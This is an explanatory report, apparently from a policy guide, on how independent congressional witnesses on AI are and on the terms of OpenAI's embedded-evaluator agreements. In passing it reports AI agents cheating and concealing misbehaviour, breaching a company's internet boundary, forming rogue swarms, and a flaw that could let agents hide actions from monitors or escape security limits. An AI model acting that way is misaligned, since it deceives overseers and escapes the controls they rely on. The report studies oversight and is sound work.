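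## Former staff, outside evaluators and academics as witnesses

Some witnesses can testify without anyone's permission. Former employees no longer have a manager at the company, professors can criticise an AI company without showing anyone a draft, and outside evaluators work for separate organisations. Few witnesses are independent in all three senses of the word, although committees often treat all of these people as independent.

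A witness is free from orders if nobody whose conduct is in question can tell them what to say, and free from financial interest if they won't gain or lose money depending on their answer. They have independent access to the facts if they can find out what happened without relying on the company to show them.

| Witness | Freedom from orders | Freedom from financial interest | Independent access to the facts |
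|---|---|---|---|
| Serving researcher | No | No: salary and often shares | Good, within the researcher's own area |
| Former employee | Yes, apart from contracts | Often not, if they kept shares | Only up to the day they left |
| Embedded assessor | Partly: the agreement limits what they may publish | Varies, and most want the company to invite them back | They see inside, but the company decides what |
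| Academic | Yes | Depends on who funds the research | Public models and published work |
| Campaigner | Yes, as far as the company goes | Depends on donors | Public information and tips |
| Government evaluator | No | Yes | Mostly what companies agree to share |

A committee that looks only for freedom from orders may end up with witnesses who can't answer a factual question about an unreleased model.

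A financial interest can make a witness more or less believable. A former OpenAI employee who still holds shares and tells senators that the company is reckless could lose money by saying so, which counts in the testimony's favour. Shares in a rival company would be a reason for suspicion. Committee members can judge this only if they know what the witness owns.

### The Senate hearing of September 2024

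On 17 September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on insiders' views of AI companies. Richard Blumenthal chaired it, with Josh Hawley as the senior Republican. All four witnesses had already left their companies. Helen Toner had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when she helped remove Sam Altman and lost her seat after he returned. William Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years and resigned in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell had co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company dismissed her in February 2021. David Evan Harris had worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023.

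Saunders gave the most specific evidence. He told the senators that for long periods at OpenAI, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A company witness would be very unlikely to volunteer this. But Saunders had left seven months earlier, so he could not say whether the flaws still existed.

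Saunders also warned that OpenAI's newest model, o1, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had released o1 five days before the hearing and had published that finding in its safety report. On this subject, the most recent he raised, Saunders knew roughly as much as any careful reader of the report.

Toner's evidence has aged better because it was about companies' aims, which change more slowly than their models. She said that outsiders often treated talk of human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic it was an entirely serious goal. Mitchell had left Google before ChatGPT existed. By 2024 she worked at Hugging Face and Harris taught at the University of California, Berkeley, so both testified as specialists at least as much as insiders.

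Daniel Kokotajlo's inside knowledge of OpenAI was 29 months old by the Senate hearing of September 2026, but his time there may still have helped him notice what was missing from public accounts of the Hugging Face attack. He told the senators that there had been several rogue swarms of agents and that METR had been able to investigate only one. He compared this to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to look into one death and forbidding questions about the other escaped dinosaurs.

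A former employee's knowledge of how a company works probably stays current longest. This includes which team tests the monitors, where it keeps the results and who signs off a release. Legislative staff can use these details to write a precise subpoena even if everything the witness knows about particular models is out of date.

Former staff are also an unrepresentative group. Those who leave angry or frightened have much more reason to testify than those who leave content. Some critics may still work at the company, but they are harder to hear from. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi notes that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed AI company insiders about extinction risk and again heard mostly from former employees. thezvi attributes this to company culture and, for some current staff, a lack of permission. A committee that hears several former employees agree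 should consider that their shared view may be why they left.

### Chris Painter and what METR can say

For the Senate hearing of 30 September 2026, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) lists as witnesses Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm and Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos. Kokotajlo also testified. None of the five worked for a company that builds the most advanced models.

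Painter told the senators that AI agents could now complete tasks that take human experts days, and that they work too fast and do too much for people to supervise in detail. Companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked the government and the companies to tell the public more about what the models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents misbehave. According to Krishnan, several senators backed this request.

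METR can speak about these subjects because companies give it access that outsiders don't have, but the terms of that access also limit what Painter can say. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and received private information about how the companies monitored AI. According to the report, METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report itself. Painter can repeat the public report to a committee, but he would presumably break an agreement if he shared non-public information that the companies hadn't approved for disclosure.

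METR also depends on companies for complete information. In June 2026 it assessed OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, partly from incidents that OpenAI had shared. METR (2026) concluded that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. Because OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour, METR saw "a reassuring sign" about the company's ability to catch worse problems. That reasoning works only if the incidents OpenAI shared were a fair sample. According to Representative Casar, OpenAI's agents had breached the company's internet boundary a month before METR published its assessment. If METR didn't know about that breach, it judged OpenAI's ability to catch problems from an incomplete list of incidents.

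In the most striking example, METR made a finding before the hearing but published it afterwards. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security limits and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the researchers had not verified the fixes. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary on 22 October, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently reveal what OpenAI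 had redacted.

Painter testified seven weeks after the researchers finished and three weeks before the summary came out. METR already had a relevant answer if a senator had asked him whether an agent could hide from OpenAI's monitors, but the agreement with OpenAI would have determined whether he could give it. The researchers had found a weakness, not an agent exploiting it, so the finding is less serious than the failure in the test case, but it is close to the kind of fact that committees have been asking for.

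Access doesn't guarantee understanding either. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Painter's warning about using AI to watch AI applies to evaluators too.

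METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Apollo's position is more complicated because it also offers a monitoring tool, Watcher. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, supported his warnings with published company figures, such as Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research. Anyone could check those figures because they are public, but a committee could also learn them without an evaluator.

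### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase. Their tasks and terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | Task | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods only |
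| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a broader review of monitors awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of whether trained models behave as intended | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
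| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI said that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, linked the programme to the voluntary White House accord OpenAI signed in September. The AI commentator thezvi noticed that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge, which promised more.

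Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published the day before the Senate hearing, argued that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. It said that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Seven weeks later, the group accepted more limited access. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" and calls the work a pilot towards embedded evaluation.

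Apollo's terms are the most detailed in public:

- **Withheld information.** OpenAI may hold information back because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad for the company.
- **Contact with staff.** OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If someone else at OpenAI approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve the company before any substantive conversation.
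- **What staff tell them.** Apollo cannot publish something based on an employee's remarks unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may tell readers so.
- **Redaction.** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

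The right to talk about redactions improves on the summer pilot, because readers will at least know where the gaps are. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential.

The rule on what staff say is harder to judge. An employee can misunderstand a test or repeat a rumour, and OpenAI has a fair interest in preventing an assessor from publishing the mistake. But to ask for confirmation, the assessor has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, which could help the company identify the source. Formal conversations also have to go on the record. Employees who worry about dismissal after the events of October would be taking a risk by telling Apollo anything their managers would rather keep quiet.

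Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool. Employees, she said, "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes a similar case for outsiders, stating that third-party assessments "protect against blind spots". If the company chooses whom assessors meet, they may miss the same problems it does.

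The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October thought the company was walking back Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors bargain over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Both men have a dispute with OpenAI, but others who have no such dispute agree on the main point. Transluce said its assessment did not involve access comparable to an employee's.

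OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside evaluators, said that the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they were checking. This is a reasonable defence of a voluntary pilot, but it doesn't address the complaint that Altman promised something else.

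The disagreement became public again in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said Apollo had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused.

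Both descriptions could be accurate, because even the largest reinforcement learning run is one part of one model's training. But Apollo has agreed to assess four claims, including whether models have tried to subvert their safeguards during use inside the company, and records of a training run can't settle that question. OpenAI could reply that Apollo will examine internal use in the second stage of its work, when it may have wider access. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That result would still be useful to legislators, as long as nobody presents it as a finding that the models are safe.

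### Whether the terms let an assessor answer a committee

The published terms mostly concern what assessors may write in their reports. The public descriptions don't settle whether the terms also govern what an assessor may say in answer to a senator's question. Infobae reports that Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees. The rule is probably meant to prevent workplace gossip, but on its face it also bars Apollo from discussing those matters with senators.

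The answer would also depend on when the question came. Once Apollo has published a report, its staff can repeat and explain it. Before then, an assessor might have to say that the work is unfinished, an accurate answer that would also suit a company's lawyers. Neither Apollo nor OpenAI has set a public date for the final report.

A subpoena would help an assessor with the confidentiality terms, as it helps former employees, but an assessor who publicly embarrasses OpenAI may still worry about not being invited back, even if nobody there has ever made such a threat. Transluce and OpenAI hope to run a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, and METR's review of monitors still needs OpenAI's agreement. Under most American whistleblower laws, an assessor would find it hard to challenge a refusal to renew an unpaid partnership.

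Assessors could ask for one more clause letting them answer a legislative committee's questions on the same terms as their reports, and say when a question touches on something the company has withheld. The company would lose little, since Apollo already has a similar right when it publishes.

### Academics and campaigners

Academics are the least subject to orders. At the September hearing, Ohm could discuss, without asking an AI company for anything, who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. But a professor who studies models can usually test only those on sale, and by the time a model is on sale, the company may have moved on to a more capable one.

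The financial interests of academics are harder to see. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation, and ten mentioned industry's influence over academics. The interviews collected opinions. They didn't measure that influence or show that any particular witness changed their evidence for money.

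On the House disclosure form, witnesses must report federal and foreign-government money from the previous 36 months that relates to the subject of the hearing, and whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in that subject. The form doesn't cover private funding or shares. A professor must therefore disclose a seat on an AI company's advisory board, but not a large gift from the company to their laboratory. A former employee doesn't have to disclose shares they still own. The Senate, where the hearings of 2024 and 2026 both took place, has no equivalent rule for all its committees, but any senator can ask witnesses who pays for their work and whether they own shares in an AI company.

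Campaigners may now find it easier to reach legislators. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade* quotes a magazine interview with Nate Soares, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. He had planned to meet one member of Congress, but six came and asked questions such as "How much time do we have?" His donors presumably share his fears. He can tell members what to worry about, but because he has no access to unreleased models, they would have to ask someone else whether a particular test failed.

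AI companies can take legal action that reaches campaigners they don't employ. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered an OpenAI subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that was campaigning for California's SB 53. Calvin said that the subpoena, issued as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also subpoenaed several other nonprofit critics, including the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers then refused to cover his group.

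OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas. He said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind its critics, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

Kwon's explanation accounts for asking whether Musk paid for Encode's brief. It is less convincing as a reason to demand messages about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's claims, or to subpoena groups that had taken no part in the lawsuit. Such subpoenas could give a company a campaigner's confidential conversations with legislators or former employees. Calvin said that he refused to hand over the documents and that OpenAI did not pursue them. He has kept criticising the company, and in November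 he called its arrangement with METR "extremely narrow", though he thought the four collaborations reasonable in themselves. A volunteer or a nervous former employee might have reacted differently to a subpoena.

### Counting witnesses by affiliation

Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You (2023), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, compiled the largest count of congressional witnesses. It covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018, sorted by the kind of organisation they came from. They found that the mix varied by committee and over time, and that partisan considerations affected whom committees turned to. Their data end before Congress began to hold frequent hearings on advanced AI, and nobody appears to have published a comparable count for those hearings.

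A count of witnesses by type would need a rule for people like Toner. At the 2024 hearing she was a researcher at Georgetown University, but the subcommittee invited her because she had sat on OpenAI's board. Of the four witnesses from 2024 and the five named from September 2026, three worked mainly at universities at the time, two ran evaluation groups, two worked for other technology companies, one led a research nonprofit, and Saunders appeared only as a former OpenAI employee. Five of the nine had previously been on the staff or board of OpenAI, Google or Meta.

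Nine witnesses at two hearings aren't enough to show who usually testifies on AI, especially since both hearings were about the industry's failings. Executives dominated other sessions, such as the first of the closed forums in 2023. A useful count would record each witness's funding and current and past employers, and would include closed meetings where attendance is known. It should also record whether the witness had seen the unreleased systems under discussion, because a hearing may have many independent experts but nobody who knows what happened.

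### The test case: the former employee

The former employee in the test case is still bound by a non-disclosure agreement, so their lawyer asks the committee for a friendly subpoena. Under oath, the witness says, "Yes. In one test last spring, before I left, a model got past the monitors and nobody noticed until afterwards."

The company replies the next day that it has since replaced those monitors. The former employee can't contradict this, and members may decide the problem is solved. They would do better to ask the witness when their access ended, what they saw firsthand, and who wrote the report on the test. With the answers, the committee can demand that report and the results of every test of the new monitors. A member should also ask whether the witness still owns shares in the company. If so, the company will find it harder to argue that the witness testified to make money.

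### The test case: the embedded assessor

The outside evaluator's position depends on how they learned of the failure. If the company's agreement copies Apollo's and the evaluator found the failure while searching the monitoring records, they can include the conclusion in a report, but the company may ask them to remove the evidence behind it. At a hearing after publication, the evaluator could say that a model had evaded its monitors but might have to decline to explain how.

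If an engineer mentioned the failure in conversation and the evaluator found no record of it, the rule on employees' remarks requires the evaluator to ask the company to confirm it, and the company may refuse. The evaluator could then tell the committee, "I asked the company to confirm something relevant to your question, and it declined." Members would learn a good deal from that. Under terms like those of the summer pilot at OpenAI, the evaluator might not be free to say even that.

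The model might also be one the company uses only internally. An evaluator working under terms like Transluce's could not share results about it with the public, and a committee would have to find out whether a closed session counts as public. The committee could save time by asking for the agreement before the hearing. Members could then see which questions the evaluator cannot answer freely and put those to the company instead.
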